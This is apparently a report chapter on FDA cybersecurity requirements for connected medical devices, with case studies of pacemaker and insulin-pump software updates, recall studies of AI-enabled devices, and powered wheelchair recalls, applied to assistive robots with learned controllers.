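A threat model is a structured account of how someone could interfere with a device. The maker lists what needs protecting, such as a wheelchair's drive commands, and works out who might interfere and by what route. It then chooses a countermeasure for each threat and records the remaining risk. FDA advises makers to assume that a hospital network contains an attacker who can alter, drop or replay messages. The model should also cover the supply chain, manufacture, maintenance and disposal.

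FDA keeps this analysis separate from ordinary safety analysis, which relies on the probability of a harm. FDA considers it impossible to estimate the probability of an attack from past data, so it asks how easily someone could exploit a weakness. The guidance gives the example of a software fault that appears occasionally in normal use. The maker might accept this as a safety risk, but an attacker who discovers the fault could trigger it continuously.

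The security architecture shows how the parts of the system connect and what protects each connection. FDA asks for at least four views. One covers the whole system, including the patient's home network, and another traces an update from the maker's server to the device. A third covers attacks that could harm several patients at once, such as one that restarts every bedside monitor on a ward. The rest follow particular functions, such as delivering therapy, through the device's operating states.

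Some of the recommended protections match gaps in the WHILL case. A device should refuse any Bluetooth connection that it has not expressly allowed, accept only cryptographically signed updates, and have a planned response if an update stops partway. Where an unauthenticated command could lead to harm, FDA also advises makers to require a physical action, such as pressing a momentary switch. This could be as much of an obstacle to a person with little hand movement as to an attacker, unless the maker accepts the head switch or other control that the person already uses.

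FDA recommends test evidence that each security requirement is met and that each countermeasure stops the threat it addresses. It also recommends vulnerability tests, including fuzz testing, which feeds the software malformed or unexpected data, and penetration testing, in which people try to break in. The penetration test report should state how independent and skilled the testers were, how long they had, what they tried and what they found. FDA suggests repeating security tests after release, for example once a year.

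FDA's labelling advice bears most directly on vulnerable users. When a maker leaves a security task to the user, such as installing updates, FDA treats this as a transfer of risk. It advises makers to transfer a task only after considering whether the user can carry it out, and to consider including the task in usability testing. A maker that followed this advice would have people with limited hand function try the update procedure before sale. Labelling should also explain when security support will end, if the maker knows.

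In its guidance, FDA writes that it also considers threats that have emerged since it cleared the predicate. Its example is alarm software for a nursing station that lacks the encryption needed against a recently discovered threat. If the maker's further data were inadequate, FDA would probably find the software not substantially equivalent. The law firm Morgan Lewis therefore warns makers in *From Vulnerability to Violation* that copying the predicate's security may not be enough.

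### Controlled and uncontrolled risk

The statute's phrase "uncontrolled risks" comes from earlier FDA advice. In its December 2016 postmarket guidance, FDA called a risk uncontrolled when a vulnerability leaves an unacceptable residual risk of patient harm. The maker rates how easily someone could exploit the flaw and how severely it could harm a patient, from "negligible" to "catastrophic", then combines the two ratings in a grid. Even when a case falls near the boundary, FDA wants the risk classed as controlled or uncontrolled.

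Two of the agency's examples involve the same flaw, an open communication port that the device does not use. In the first, a design feature stops anyone from loading firmware remotely, so an attacker would need physical access, and the agency considers the risk controlled. In the second, nothing prevents someone from loading unauthorised firmware that could compromise safety, and the agency considers the risk uncontrolled even though nobody has reported a serious injury.

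The decision sets the urgency. If the risk is controlled, the maker can send out a routine update, usually without reporting it to FDA as a correction or waiting for premarket review. If the risk is uncontrolled, the maker must fix it as quickly as possible and report it. FDA does not intend to enforce the reporting rule, though, when a maker meets four conditions:

- it knows of no serious adverse event or death linked to the flaw;
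- within 30 days of learning of the flaw, it tells customers, identifies interim protections and draws up a plan;
- within 60 days it distributes a tested fix;
- it belongs to an organisation through which companies share information about threats to medical devices.

The 30- and 60-day periods are therefore conditions for leniency over reporting, and the statute still requires a critical patch "as soon as possible". WHILL restored a secure connection six months after the public disclosure.

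Interim protections can also cause harm, and FDA advises that they should not introduce more risk than the original flaw. In one of its examples, the maker tells hospitals to take a device off the network until a patch arrives. A hospital can usually work around that, but a wheelchair user may not be able to. A maker could easily rate a week without the wheelchair as "inconvenience or temporary discomfort", the lowest level on FDA's severity scale. FDA's definition of patient harm includes damage to health, so a maker could count pressure sores or missed meals if it thought to consider them.

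### How the duties are enforced

FDA has the most power over a device before it is sold. According to FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, makers now file 510(k) submissions through an electronic template, and the agency puts a submission on hold if the cybersecurity section lacks accurate answers or the relevant attachments. FDA can also refuse clearance because of security failings.

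After the sale, failing to comply with the part of section 524B on secure processes and patches is a prohibited act under the same law. The guidance does not extend this to the plan or the SBOM, which suggests that FDA would enforce those requirements mainly through the submission. A device may also be misbranded, which is a separate violation, if its labelling contains inadequate security information.

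The False Claims Act is a second route. It lets the US government recover money that it paid because of false claims, and private people can sue on its behalf and keep a share. According to the Justice Department's *Illumina Inc. to Pay $9.8M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*, published in July 2025, the government alleged that the gene-sequencing company Illumina sold vulnerable systems to federal agencies between February 2016 and September 2023, and that it falsely represented that its software met cybersecurity standards. Erica Lenore, a former Illumina director, brought the case and received $1.9 million of the settlement. No court ruled on liability, and Illumina rejected the accusations, as SC Media reported in *Illumina to pay $9.8M to resolve alleged cyber faults*.

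The case concerned laboratory equipment with no learned controller, and it did not test section 524B. Morgan Lewis notes that the complaint relied on FDA's older quality system rules, and expects the new statute to give prosecutors a clearer basis because manufacturers now make express statements to FDA about security. Inside Privacy's *Latest Cybersecurity False Claims Act Settlement with Diagnostics Provider* describes the settlement as one of several with government contractors. The False Claims Act could apply to an assistive robot such as a wheelchair if a federal programme pays for it, but not if a person buys it with their own money. The owner of an insecure chair would not receive any of the recovered money.

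### Counterparts for a learned controller

The guidance mentions artificial intelligence only in passing, where FDA writes that its security objectives may apply to devices that contain AI. Extending the individual items to a learned controller, such as a wheelchair model that uses camera images to decide when to brake for a kerb, is analysis without regulatory authority.

The counterpart of the SBOM would list the model's weights with a version number, any outside model the maker started from, and the training datasets. If a supplier admitted that one dataset contained mislabelled kerbs, the maker could find every affected chair. The list would help less with repairs than an ordinary SBOM, which lets engineers find a faulty library and replace it without changing the rest of the program. Because all the datasets shape the weights together, the maker has to retrain the model to correct a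 faulty one, and the new model may behave differently in places unrelated to the mislabelled kerbs.

The threat model would need to treat the camera as a possible route of attack. Without connecting to the chair, an attacker could tamper with the training data or place a misleading printed pattern in front of the chair. Authentication does not protect against the printed pattern. Neither does FDA's advice to check that incoming data are well formed and within safe limits, because an image of the pattern would pass both checks.

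Tests with manipulated images would correspond to fuzz testing and penetration testing. Engineers would vary light, rain and angle, and search for small changes that make the model miss a kerb. Finding these failures is similar to finding security flaws, but repairing them is different. If a wheelchair accepts a stranger's Bluetooth command, engineers can add a rule that rejects every command without a valid key, and then check the rule. If the model misses a kerb in low sun, they can train it on that image until the chair brakes, but this does not show that the chair will brake at the next kerb in low sun.

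The maker still has to estimate the error rate. If the model fails at a proportion *p* of kerbs, the chance of passing *n* independent tests without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a *p* of roughly 3/*n*, so after 3,000 kerbs without a failure, the maker can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about one in 1,000. A person who meets 20 kerbs a day meets 7,300 a year, and with one failure per 1,000 kerbs, the chair would fail about seven times in that year. Showing that it fails less than once a year would take about 22,000 tests without a failure. The calculation also assumes that the test kerbs resemble the ones outside the user's home, and the maker would have to repeat the work after retraining the model.

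Tests of ordinary software also cover only a sample of situations, and a patch can introduce a new fault, so this contrast is not absolute. It is clearest for flaws like a missing authentication check, where engineers can inspect one rule that covers all cases.

The distinction between controlled and uncontrolled risk also needs adjusting. Every model makes some errors, so a maker would have to decide in advance what error rate is acceptable for a given harm. FDA's security method avoids probabilities because an attacker chooses when to attack. That reasoning applies to manipulated inputs, but analysing ordinary mistakes at kerbs requires probabilities, as in conventional safety analysis, so a maker would have to do both analyses for the same model.

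Of these cybersecurity practices, keeping version records is the easiest to apply to AI errors. FDA advises makers to assess a vulnerability separately for each software version still in use, and they could do the same for braking errors if a chair logged its model version with every incident. Returning to an older version needs to be treated differently for braking errors. FDA discourages it for security reasons, but if a new model brakes badly, the previous one may be the quickest remedy. The guidance could permit this, since it lets a maker sign a special authorisation for a downgrade in exceptional cases.

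The guidance could matter a good deal for retrained models because FDA considers a change to an algorithm unlikely to affect cybersecurity if the software's structure and connections stay the same. For such a change, the maker still supplies an SBOM, but it can refer to its earlier plan and answer two questions about serious vulnerabilities instead of submitting the full security documentation. This is sensible for pairing and signing, which retraining does not change. However, the security file could stay almost the same while the chair's driving changed, so the rest of FDA's review would have to catch any deterioration.

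### Devices outside the law

The requirements do not apply to submissions that FDA received before 29 March 2023. A device submitted earlier becomes subject to them only if the maker changes it in a way that needs new premarket review, according to FDA's FAQs. The requirements did not apply to either WHILL chair as first cleared. The rule gives makers of older devices some reason to avoid improvements that would trigger a review, including security improvements.

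A note to the U.S. Code preserves FDA's authority to ensure the cybersecurity of devices it cleared or approved before the law passed. The 2016 postmarket guidance also covers these devices, but it is only advice. The law firm Morgan Lewis finds no exception for makers that need a new clearance but cannot meet the requirements because their equipment is too old to patch. The statute lets FDA exempt types of device by publishing a list, but an exemption would remove the maker's duty without fixing the flaw.

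The other gap is low-risk devices that need no premarket submission. Section 524B places its duties on the person who makes a submission, so it does not require the makers of these devices to supply a plan, an SBOM or patches. FDA intends its 2026 recommendations to apply to exempt devices too, but they are not binding.

Powered feeding devices appear to be exempt from the 510(k) process. Innolitics' *21 CFR 890.5050* reproduces the rule for daily activity assist devices, which include a "modified adaptor or utensil" for tasks such as dressing and eating. These devices are in Class I and exempt from 510(k). The rule does not mention robots, but the current version of the feeding robot Obi is a Class I device in the United States, which fits the rule. The definition already covered eating aids in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013).

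The same rule exempts non-sterile devices from most of FDA's manufacturing quality requirements. Yet FDA describes its quality regulation as applying design and development requirements to software-automated devices of every class. The exemption from premarket review also has limits. For instance, it ends if a device works by a fundamentally different technology from others of its type. A model that decides when to move a spoon towards a person's mouth is arguably such a technology. Unless FDA accepted that argument, a maker could add a learned controller and a Wi-Fi connection to a feeding arm without having to give the agency any cybersecurity evidence before sale.

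## A pacemaker and an insulin pump app whose updates carried risks

US law now obliges makers of connected devices to offer patches, but a patch replaces software that was working, and the replacement can fail. Figures for that risk are available from two American cases, a 2017 security update for pacemakers and a 2024 update to a phone app for an insulin pump. Users of these devices, like users of powered wheelchairs, cannot simply put them aside while somebody repairs the software. However, neither device is a robot, and neither fault came from a learned controller.

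### Abbott's pacemaker update

A pacemaker sends electrical pulses to a heart that beats too slowly or not at all. Clinics adjust many models by radio. The security firm MedSec found flaws in the radio link of pacemakers from St. Jude Medical, which Abbott later bought. According to CISA's *Abbott Laboratories’ Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (2017), a nearby attacker could bypass the authentication and issue commands, or repeatedly send wake-up signals to run down the battery. The authentication flaw scored 7.5 out of 10 for severity. Its scorers used the setting for attacks from close by, unlike the scorers of the WHILL flaw.

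CISA judged that an attack would take high skill. Researchers had demonstrated one publicly, but nobody had published the attack code, and Abbott knew of no attack on a patient. The new firmware restricted the commands a pacemaker would accept by radio and added protection against repeated wake-up signals. An outside security firm confirmed that these changes worked, whereas the researchers who broke into the WHILL chair could not check that company's first fix.

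About 465,000 implanted pacemakers were eligible, as Fox Business' *Abbott Releases New Software Updates to Protect Pacemakers From Hacking* reported. Abbott's *Important Cybersecurity Advisory* (2017), a letter to doctors, ruled out remote installation. Each patient had to visit a clinic, where the update went as follows:

1. The clinician connected to the pacemaker with a programmer, the console that clinics use to adjust these devices, and could print the patient's settings as a record.
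2. The clinician held a wand over the implant while the programmer sent the firmware, which took about three minutes.
3. During those minutes the pacemaker ran in a back-up mode, which paced the heart at a basic 67 beats a minute.
4. The pacemaker then returned to its earlier settings, and the clinician checked that it had left back-up mode and kept its settings and data.

Abbott also gave doctors predicted rates at which this could go wrong, based on its earlier firmware updates. Multiplying those rates by 465,000 gives the number of failures to expect if every patient had the update.

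| Malfunction | Rate | Expected number | What a clinic can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The update does not complete and the old firmware reloads | 0.161% | About 749 | Try again |
| The pacemaker loses its settings | 0.023% | About 107 | Re-enter them from the printout |
| The pacemaker stops working altogether | 0.003% | About 14 | Pace the heart by other means and replace the device |

The last figure is rough, because a rate rounded to 0.003% could mean 12 to 16 devices. Abbott suggested that patients who depend on pacing get the update where temporary pacing and a replacement pacemaker are available.

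### Updating or waiting

Abbott advised against precautionary replacement of the pacemakers. According to the American Hospital Association (2017), the FDA recommended that doctors and patients discuss the update at the next regular visit and decide whether it suited the patient. Abbott suggested considering the patient's dependence on pacing, the age of the device and the patient's preference.

A simple comparison explains why these matter. Let *u* be the chance that the update disables the pacemaker, and *a* the chance that an attacker would disable it at some point in its remaining life if the patient did not update. Let *Hᵤ* and *Hₐ* be the harm that each event would do. If the update blocks every attack, and if the lesser malfunctions do no lasting harm, updating is safer when

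*a* × *Hₐ* > *u* × *Hᵤ*.

If a pacemaker failure during the update were as harmful as an attack, the update would be worth having when the chance of an attack is above 0.003%, or one in about 33,000. Across all the patients, attackers would have to disable more than 14 pacemakers for waiting to be the worse policy. But a failure in a prepared clinic is less harmful, because staff there can restore the patient's heartbeat. If that makes it a tenth as harmful as an attack in the street, the threshold falls to one in about 333,000.

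Nobody knew *a*. FDA's guidance recognises that past data cannot supply it, and one person publishing working attack code could have raised the chance of attack for every patient at once. A doctor could, however, judge how the other terms differed between patients. A patient whose pacemaker was due for replacement within the year could reasonably wait, because the old device had little time left to be attacked and the new one would come with the firmware installed. Someone with many years of battery left had more to gain from the update, and someone whose heart mostly beat by itself had less to lose whether they updated or not.

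Waiting also let patients get the update later if an attack appeared, but this option had limited value because clinics could not have updated everyone quickly. At three minutes each, updating all 465,000 patients would have taken more than 23,000 hours of holding a wand, not counting the rest of each appointment.

### What happened to the patients who updated

Abbott's *Clinical Update* (2019) reports about 406,000 updates worldwide, including those to implanted defibrillators, which give a shock to stop a dangerous heart rhythm. Complications of any type followed 0.032% of the updates, or about 130. The rate for pacemakers alone was 0.050%. These figures can't be compared directly with the 2017 forecast, because a pacemaker that reloads its old firmware without the patient noticing has malfunctioned but doesn't count as a complication.

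The back-up mode caused most of the problems. Its fixed pacing caused discomfort in 0.020% of updates, or about 81 people. Another 0.004% of updates, or about 16, led to surgery. Some of these patients had defibrillators with an existing hardware fault that could leave the device stuck in back-up mode, and Abbott was preparing programmer software to avoid this. The programmer already blocked an update if it detected a fast heart rate, because a defibrillator cannot give a shock while the firmware is loading.

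Only about a quarter of Abbott's active devices had received the update after two years. *The Case for a Hippocratic Oath for Connected Medical Devices*, a viewpoint article, cites a study in which 25% of patients had the update at their next clinic visit and none suffered a pacing failure. The supervised procedure was therefore safe for those patients, but most devices still had the old flaw. *Cybersecurity breaches in medical devices*, a review of FDA's safety communications, reports that doctors could switch off the radio link on defibrillators that could not take the update. WHILL's owners received a similar remedy in March 2026.

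### The t:connect app

Tandem Diabetes Care's t:slim X2 pump delivers insulin under the skin, and its Control-IQ software adjusts the dose from current and predicted glucose readings. The t:connect phone app displays information from the pump and gives limited control over it. On 12 February 2024 Tandem released version 2.7 of the app for iPhones. The fault, which FDA's *Tandem Diabetes Care, Inc. Recalls Version 2.7 of the Apple iOS t:connect* (2024) describes, lay in the app and not in the dosing software:

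1. The app crashed, and the phone's operating system automatically restarted it.
2. The cycle repeated on and off, and caused excessive Bluetooth traffic with the pump.
3. The traffic drained the pump's battery, so the pump could shut down sooner than the user expected.
4. Insulin delivery stopped. Without insulin, blood sugar rises and can lead to diabetic ketoacidosis, which can be fatal.

The FDA classified the recall as Class I. It counted 85,863 affected devices in the United States and, by 15 April 2024, 224 reported injuries and no deaths, or about one reported injury for every 380 devices. Even allowing for the limits of such reports, this is far above the rate at which Abbott expected its update to disable a pacemaker. The app was the less critical of the two pieces of software, and its faulty version would have passed a signature check.

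Tandem's letter of 26 March asked users to install version 2.7.1. In August Tandem Diabetes Care (2024) acknowledged that some customers' batteries were still running down after that fix. Version 2.8.2 followed on 20 August, more than six months after the original release.

The letter's other advice remained more useful because it did not depend on the fix. Tandem told users to have the pump at or near full charge before going to sleep, to start charging at the first low-battery alert, and to carry back-up supplies for delivering insulin. Most people could do this the same evening. Someone who cannot plug in a charger without help would also need the warning to reach a carer. At night, a low-battery alert helps only if it wakes someone.

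A staged release limits how many people a faulty update reaches. The maker offers the update to a small group, watches for trouble for a set period, and widens the release only if nothing goes wrong. At a rate of one injury report per 380 users, a first group of 1,000 would have had a 93% chance of producing at least one report. Pumps losing charge unusually fast would show up sooner and in more people, so the maker would not have to wait for an injury.

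The method is unlikely to catch rare failures. A first group of 1,000 pacemaker patients would have had only a 3% chance of including one whose device stopped working, and a 95% chance would have required about 100,000 patients. For failures that rare, patients have to rely on clinic supervision and a spare pacemaker.

### Updates that needed correcting

In two more recent cases, a repair went wrong. Boston Scientific's Accolade pacemakers have a fallback called Safety Mode. FDA's *Accolade Pacemaker Devices by Boston Scientific* (2024) explains that a manufacturing problem in some batteries can push the pacemaker into this mode permanently. The mode's limited functions do not regulate every patient's heart properly, so a pacemaker that enters it needs replacing. Abbott's back-up mode was needed for three minutes while a clinician watched, but Safety Mode can begin at home and last until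 replacement surgery.

In August 2025 Boston Scientific released an update, Brady SMR5, to keep pacemakers out of Safety Mode. It tests the battery and switches off the wireless link before a weak battery can trigger that mode. According to the FDA, the company replaced its notice to customers within three weeks because the update had two unintended behaviours. Sometimes it did not switch the link off completely, which left some of the original risk. In other cases a magnet near the pacemaker disturbed the battery test, and the update switched off the link although the battery was sound.

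That error mattered because a clinic can discover Safety Mode only at an office visit or through remote monitoring. The false alarm cut off remote monitoring, so the clinic could learn of a real switch to Safety Mode only at an office visit. Boston Scientific later told clinics that restoring monitoring for these patients required turning the link back on with the next update and replacing the patient's remote monitoring communicator.

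Boston Scientific maintained that the update's benefits still outweighed the risks of replacing pacemakers preventively. This is a fair argument against surgery, but it does not address whether more testing with magnets could have caught the error before release. The replacement update, Brady SMR6, came in March 2026. FDA's *Pacemaker Correction* reports four deaths and 2,557 serious injuries by then, but these figures cover the battery problem as a whole, and FDA does not attribute them to the update. FDA also warns that one of the fault codes may be oversensitive, so some patients could have a pacemaker removed too early.

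The other case is an insulin pump, the MiniMed 780G. Software versions 6.60 and 6.61 could stop insulin delivery until the user restarted it, and the company issued version 6.62 to fix this. According to MiniMed's *Urgent Medical Device Correction* (2026), if the user was wearing a particular glucose sensor during that update, the installation appeared to succeed, but a later safety check could permanently stop the pump and set off a siren that nobody could silence.

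By 5 February 2026 MiniMed had received 141 complaints about this, compared with 119 about the original stoppage. It had one report of major harm and could not confirm the cause. FDA graded the recall Class II, according to Cardiovascular Business' *Software errors lead to major insulin pump recall*. The pump's alarm was loud and clear, but by then the user could only find another way to take insulin. The earlier warning, to restart the sensor straight after the update even if everything seemed to be working, was more useful. An "update successful" message is poor evidence of safety if the maker has not tested the update with the accessories people wear.

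### When the update replaces a learned controller

In an ordinary update, engineers can list the lines of code they changed and concentrate their tests there, although they can still miss faults, as the magnet and sensor cases show. If the maker of the kerb-braking wheelchair retrains its model, its engineers will have no such list from which to work out which kerbs the chair now treats differently.

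An improvement on average can hide new failures. If the old model misses 20 kerbs in a test set of 20,000 and the new one misses 10, the error rate has halved, but all 10 may be kerbs that the old model handled correctly. Someone who crosses one of those kerbs every day now faces a daily risk that wasn't there before. They may also have learned where the chair needed watching before the update, and that knowledge is now out of date. The maker should therefore report new failures separately from the overall error rate.

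Abbott's forecast is harder to imitate here. Its rates described installation faults, which probably recur at similar rates from one firmware update to the next. The driving errors of one retrained model are less useful for predicting those of its successor, so the risks of both updating and waiting become uncertain. The maker can reduce the uncertainty by running the new model silently first. The old model keeps driving while the new one receives the same camera images, and the chair logs each moment when the new model would have acted differently. If 500 chairs each meet 20 kerbs a day, a month gives 300,000 encounters, though far fewer different kerbs, because people repeat their routes. Silent running cannot show how the person in the chair would react to the new braking, so a staged release still has to follow.

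Supervision also needs to continue after the update is installed. A three-minute clinic visit will reveal a failed download, but it is too short to show that a wheelchair misjudges wet kerbs. A therapist could accompany the user on their usual routes after the update, and the manufacturer could monitor the logs over the following weeks. Home visits would suit people who find travel difficult, but they cost money, and Abbott's experience suggests that many users would go without the update if it required an appointment.

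As a fallback, the chair could switch to a slow mode in which written rules replace the model and the user steers directly. This helps only users who can steer unaided, and some people will have a learned controller because they cannot. For them the safer fallback is probably the previous model, stored on the chair and able to take over without a phone or an internet connection. The maker would have to test any fallback with the people who would rely on it, for as long as they might need it.

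Keeping the old model also lets the user return to it, provided that doing so does not bring back an old security flaw. If the kerb model and a Bluetooth fix that keeps strangers out arrive in one file, a user who finds the new braking less safe can return to the old model only by giving up the fix. Separate files would let the user return to the old model and keep the fix. The user still needs this option when FDA has approved a type of change in advance and the maker needs no new submission.

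The maker could use the logged disagreements to tell users, for example, that the chair now stops further from door frames and may brake later at low kerbs in bright sun, and that they should cross familiar kerbs slowly for the first week. This would be more useful than a notice of "improved obstacle detection", which doesn't tell users what to do. The maker could also let users choose the day of the update, so that the chair doesn't change overnight before a journey alone.

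## What recall records show about AI-enabled devices and powered wheelchairs

Abbott could forecast how often its pacemaker update would fail because it had records of earlier updates. Assistive robots with learned controllers are too new to have such a history. The closest public evidence is in the FDA's recall and adverse event records, which cover other kinds of AI-enabled devices, powered wheelchairs that follow explicitly programmed rules, and surgical robots that copy a surgeon's hand movements.

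### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

FDA publishes a list of the AI-enabled medical devices it has authorised. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 of these devices to FDA's recall database in November 2024. They used FDA's public summary of each device to note whether the maker had reported any clinical validation, meaning a test on patients or on patient data. They counted each pairing of a recall number with a device as one event, so one device could have many events.

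Makers had recalled 60 of the 950 devices (6.3%), in 182 events. Of these events, 109 involved wrong diagnoses or measurements, 44 involved a delay or loss of function, and only 14 involved a physical hazard. When the study ended, 108 events were still open, including 20 that had been open for more than three years.

About 43% of the recall events fell within a year of clearance, roughly double the figure for all 510(k) devices. The 43% is a share of recalls, not of devices. Part of the gap may come from the age of the devices, since a product cleared in 2023 could only have had an early recall by November 2024. After allowing for this, the researchers estimate that makers recall 3.4% of devices in the first year and 8.2% within five years, so the risk does seem to be highest at the start.

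Lee and colleagues then modelled the odds that a device had been recalled, adjusting for its medical specialty and whether FDA had cleared it before 2020. The odds were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7) and 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies (2.4 to 14.6). These companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recall events and 99% of the recalled units.

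*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) examined 903 devices that FDA had listed by the end of August 2024, mainly to see what FDA's public documents reveal about clinical studies. Makers had recalled 43 of the devices (4.8%), typically a little over a year after authorisation.

| Clinical study in FDA's public documents | Devices | Recalled |
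|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| Explicitly none | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| No information | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

Even the 505 reported studies were often thin. Only 12 were randomised trials, and for 259 the documents did not give the design.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers the same 903 devices as the study by Windecker and colleagues, and Windecker was also on its team. It uses hazard ratios to estimate how much each feature of a device affected its risk of recall, which Windecker and colleagues did not calculate. The hazard is the chance that a device without a recall so far will have one in the next short period, and the ratio compares that chance between two groups. The paper also uses adverse event reports and safety notices from regulators in 18 European countries.

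| Feature | Hazard ratio | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Software combined with hardware (against software alone) | 4.45 | 1.92–10.66 |
| Safety notice in Europe only (against no report or notice) | 4.28 | 1.01–13.10 |
| European notice and US report | 2.77 | 0.87–14.28 |
| Reported problem with how people used the device | 3.33 | 0.97–10.71 |
| Report with too little information to classify | 3.09 | 0.90–12.87 |
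| Not eligible for outside review | 1.67 | 0.86–5.05 |
| Radiology device | 1.52 | 0.84–5.20 |
| No information on a clinical study | 1.39 | 0.84–3.52 |
| Not eligible to report malfunctions in summary form | 0.48 | 0.13–1.09 |

A ratio of 1 means no difference. Most of the intervals include 1, and only the first excludes it comfortably. The researchers still counted a feature as raising the risk if their model gave at least an 80% probability that the ratio was above 1, which is a looser test than usual. They concluded from this test that missing information on clinical studies was linked to recall, but the evidence is weak. The model estimates a typical device's one-year recall risk at 3.7% with a clinical study, 4.9% without one and 5.4% where this information is missing, and the intervals around these figures overlap almost entirely.

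### Different counts, and the problem of cause

The list grew between August and November 2024, which explains why one team had 903 devices and the other 950. This growth cannot explain the whole difference between 43 and 60 recalled devices, because more than a third of the 47 extra devices would have had to be recalled within weeks. The rest probably comes from new recalls of older devices and different ways of matching devices to recalls. A third study, *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, counted 878 devices up to March 2024 but included only Class II devices.

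Both 2025 studies are snapshots of public records, so they cannot show that skipping a clinical study causes recalls. A recall happens when a maker finds a fault and acts on it, and a careful maker may find more faults than a careless one. Large companies also sell more units, so more people can notice a problem. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for the number of units sold. They suggested that investors' pressure for fast launches might explain the public company result, but left this for further study.

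Makers recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with hardware and 2.1% of software-only products. If products with hardware are less likely to have a clinical study, batteries, cables and motors may also explain some of the risk that Lee and colleagues found for unvalidated devices. Ren and colleagues accounted for hardware and found a ratio of only 1.39 for missing clinical information. Their method also pulls weak associations towards 1, so the true ratio may lie between the two results.

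### How few of these devices are robots

Neither team counted robots, but the number must be small. Of the 903 devices, 664 were software only, and 692 were in radiology, where a typical product helps a doctor read a scan. Windecker and colleagues grouped eleven specialties as "other", including physical medicine (which covers powered wheelchairs), orthopaedics and general surgery. That group contained 41 devices, or 4.5% of the total. A few robots may be listed under other specialties.

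Some robots will be missing from FDA's list of AI-enabled devices. FDA compiles the list by searching its regulatory documents for AI-related terms and does not consider it complete, according to Reuters' February 2026 investigation, *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*. Only two devices on the 2024 list were exempt from 510(k), so feeding arms, which appear to be exempt, are unlikely to be included.

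The recall rates therefore can't be carried over to assistive robots. If a program mislabels a scan, a doctor has a chance to notice before treating the patient, but a wheelchair that misjudges a kerb has already moved by the time anyone can notice. The finding most relevant to robots is the higher recall rate for software combined with hardware, since every robot combines the two. But the ratio of 4.45 compares all hardware products with all software products, and it does not separate faults in a trained model from faults in a connector.

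### Human studies before sale, or clearances that expire

Lee and colleagues proposed that FDA require a prospective study, which follows patients from the start, before clearing an AI device. Alternatively, FDA could issue temporary clearances that lapse unless the maker supplies confirming data. In an interview with MedTech Dive, co-author Tinglong Dai suggested a five-year limit for devices with no public clinical data or other proof of effectiveness in real use.

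HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization, clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026) reports on a study by Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues of the 1,357 AI devices the FDA had authorised by December 2025. They linked only 2.5% of the devices to registered prospective trials and found that only three had been evaluated for clinical effectiveness.

The case for human studies is stronger for an assistive robot than for most products on the list, because how well the robot works depends partly on how the person sits, moves and reacts. A feeding arm that performs well with healthy volunteers may fail with someone whose head drifts to one side. But recruiting enough people with the relevant conditions is slow, and a small maker may not be able to pay for it.

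Expiry would let a device reach users sooner and still put pressure on the maker to collect evidence, but it carries a risk that Lee and colleagues do not discuss. If a clearance for scan-reading software lapses, the hospital's doctors can go back to reading scans themselves. The owner of a wheelchair whose clearance lapses would presumably keep the chair, but the maker would have less reason to supply updates and parts. An expiry rule for assistive robots would need to require makers to keep supporting those already in use.

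### Recalls of powered wheelchairs

FDA's wheelchair records concern machines without a learned controller, but they show how faults in driving software and controls are found and how repairs reach users. Permobil found that the firmware for its M5 Corpus powered wheelchair lacked some of its drive-inhibit logic, which blocks or limits driving when it would be unsafe. According to FDA, the chair might therefore drive when it should not and become unstable. Permobil emailed a technical bulletin in June 2025 and sent the correction to the chairs over the mobile phone network. Users were not to drive during installation, and the joystick display confirmed when it had finished.

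FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Permobil M3 Corpus Power Wheelchair* (2026) describes a similar omission in another model. A raised seat makes the chair easier to tip by lifting its centre of gravity, so the firmware should limit the chair's speed. The M3 firmware did not limit speed once the seat was more than 50 millimetres up. In a March 2024 letter, Permobil asked dealers to keep each chair until the firmware update had installed or, if that was impossible, to tell the user to let the pending update finish.

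FDA posted both recalls on 24 July 2026 and noted that Permobil had reported them retroactively. US rules require a maker to report a correction within ten working days if it is meant to reduce a risk to health. Permobil may at first have judged that these corrections did not qualify. The delay probably did not leave many chairs unrepaired, because the updates had gone out long before, but it kept the faults out of the public record, so a researcher counting wheelchair recalls in 2025 would have missed both. Lee and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in their data, which exclude software updates that makers did not label as recalls.

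The Quantum Rehab recall of June 2026 concerns reminder messages that could stop a moving chair. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Quantum Rehab* (2026) lists 1,102 units. Pride Mobility, the maker, wrote to dealers and users the same day. It told users to switch off the "Remind Me Later" option immediately and book an appointment with the dealer, who would install a new version of the Q-Logic control software. Switching off the option was a good interim measure because it removed the trigger and left the chair fully usable.

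The largest of these recalls involved a hardware fault rather than software. FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Smart Drive MX2 SpeedControl Dial* (2025) lists the cause as a faulty electrical connection between the speed dial and the motor that helps propel a manual wheelchair. The August 2025 recall replaced a narrower one from December 2024 and covered every dial distributed between April 2022 and July 2025. Customers therefore kept receiving dials for about six months after the first recall, though some of those dials may have been replacements.

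| Product | Fault | FDA class | Units | Start of recall to FDA posting | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permobil M5 Corpus | Missing drive-inhibit logic | II | 715 | 400 days | Update over the mobile network |
| Permobil M3 Corpus | No speed limit with the seat raised | II | 140 | 876 days | Update over the mobile network, checked by the dealer where possible |
| Quantum Q6 Edge HD | Reminder message could stop the chair | II | 1,102 | 36 days | Update installed by the dealer |
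| SmartDrive speed dial | Faulty electrical connection | I | 25,389 | 31 days | Stop using the dial and switch to another control |

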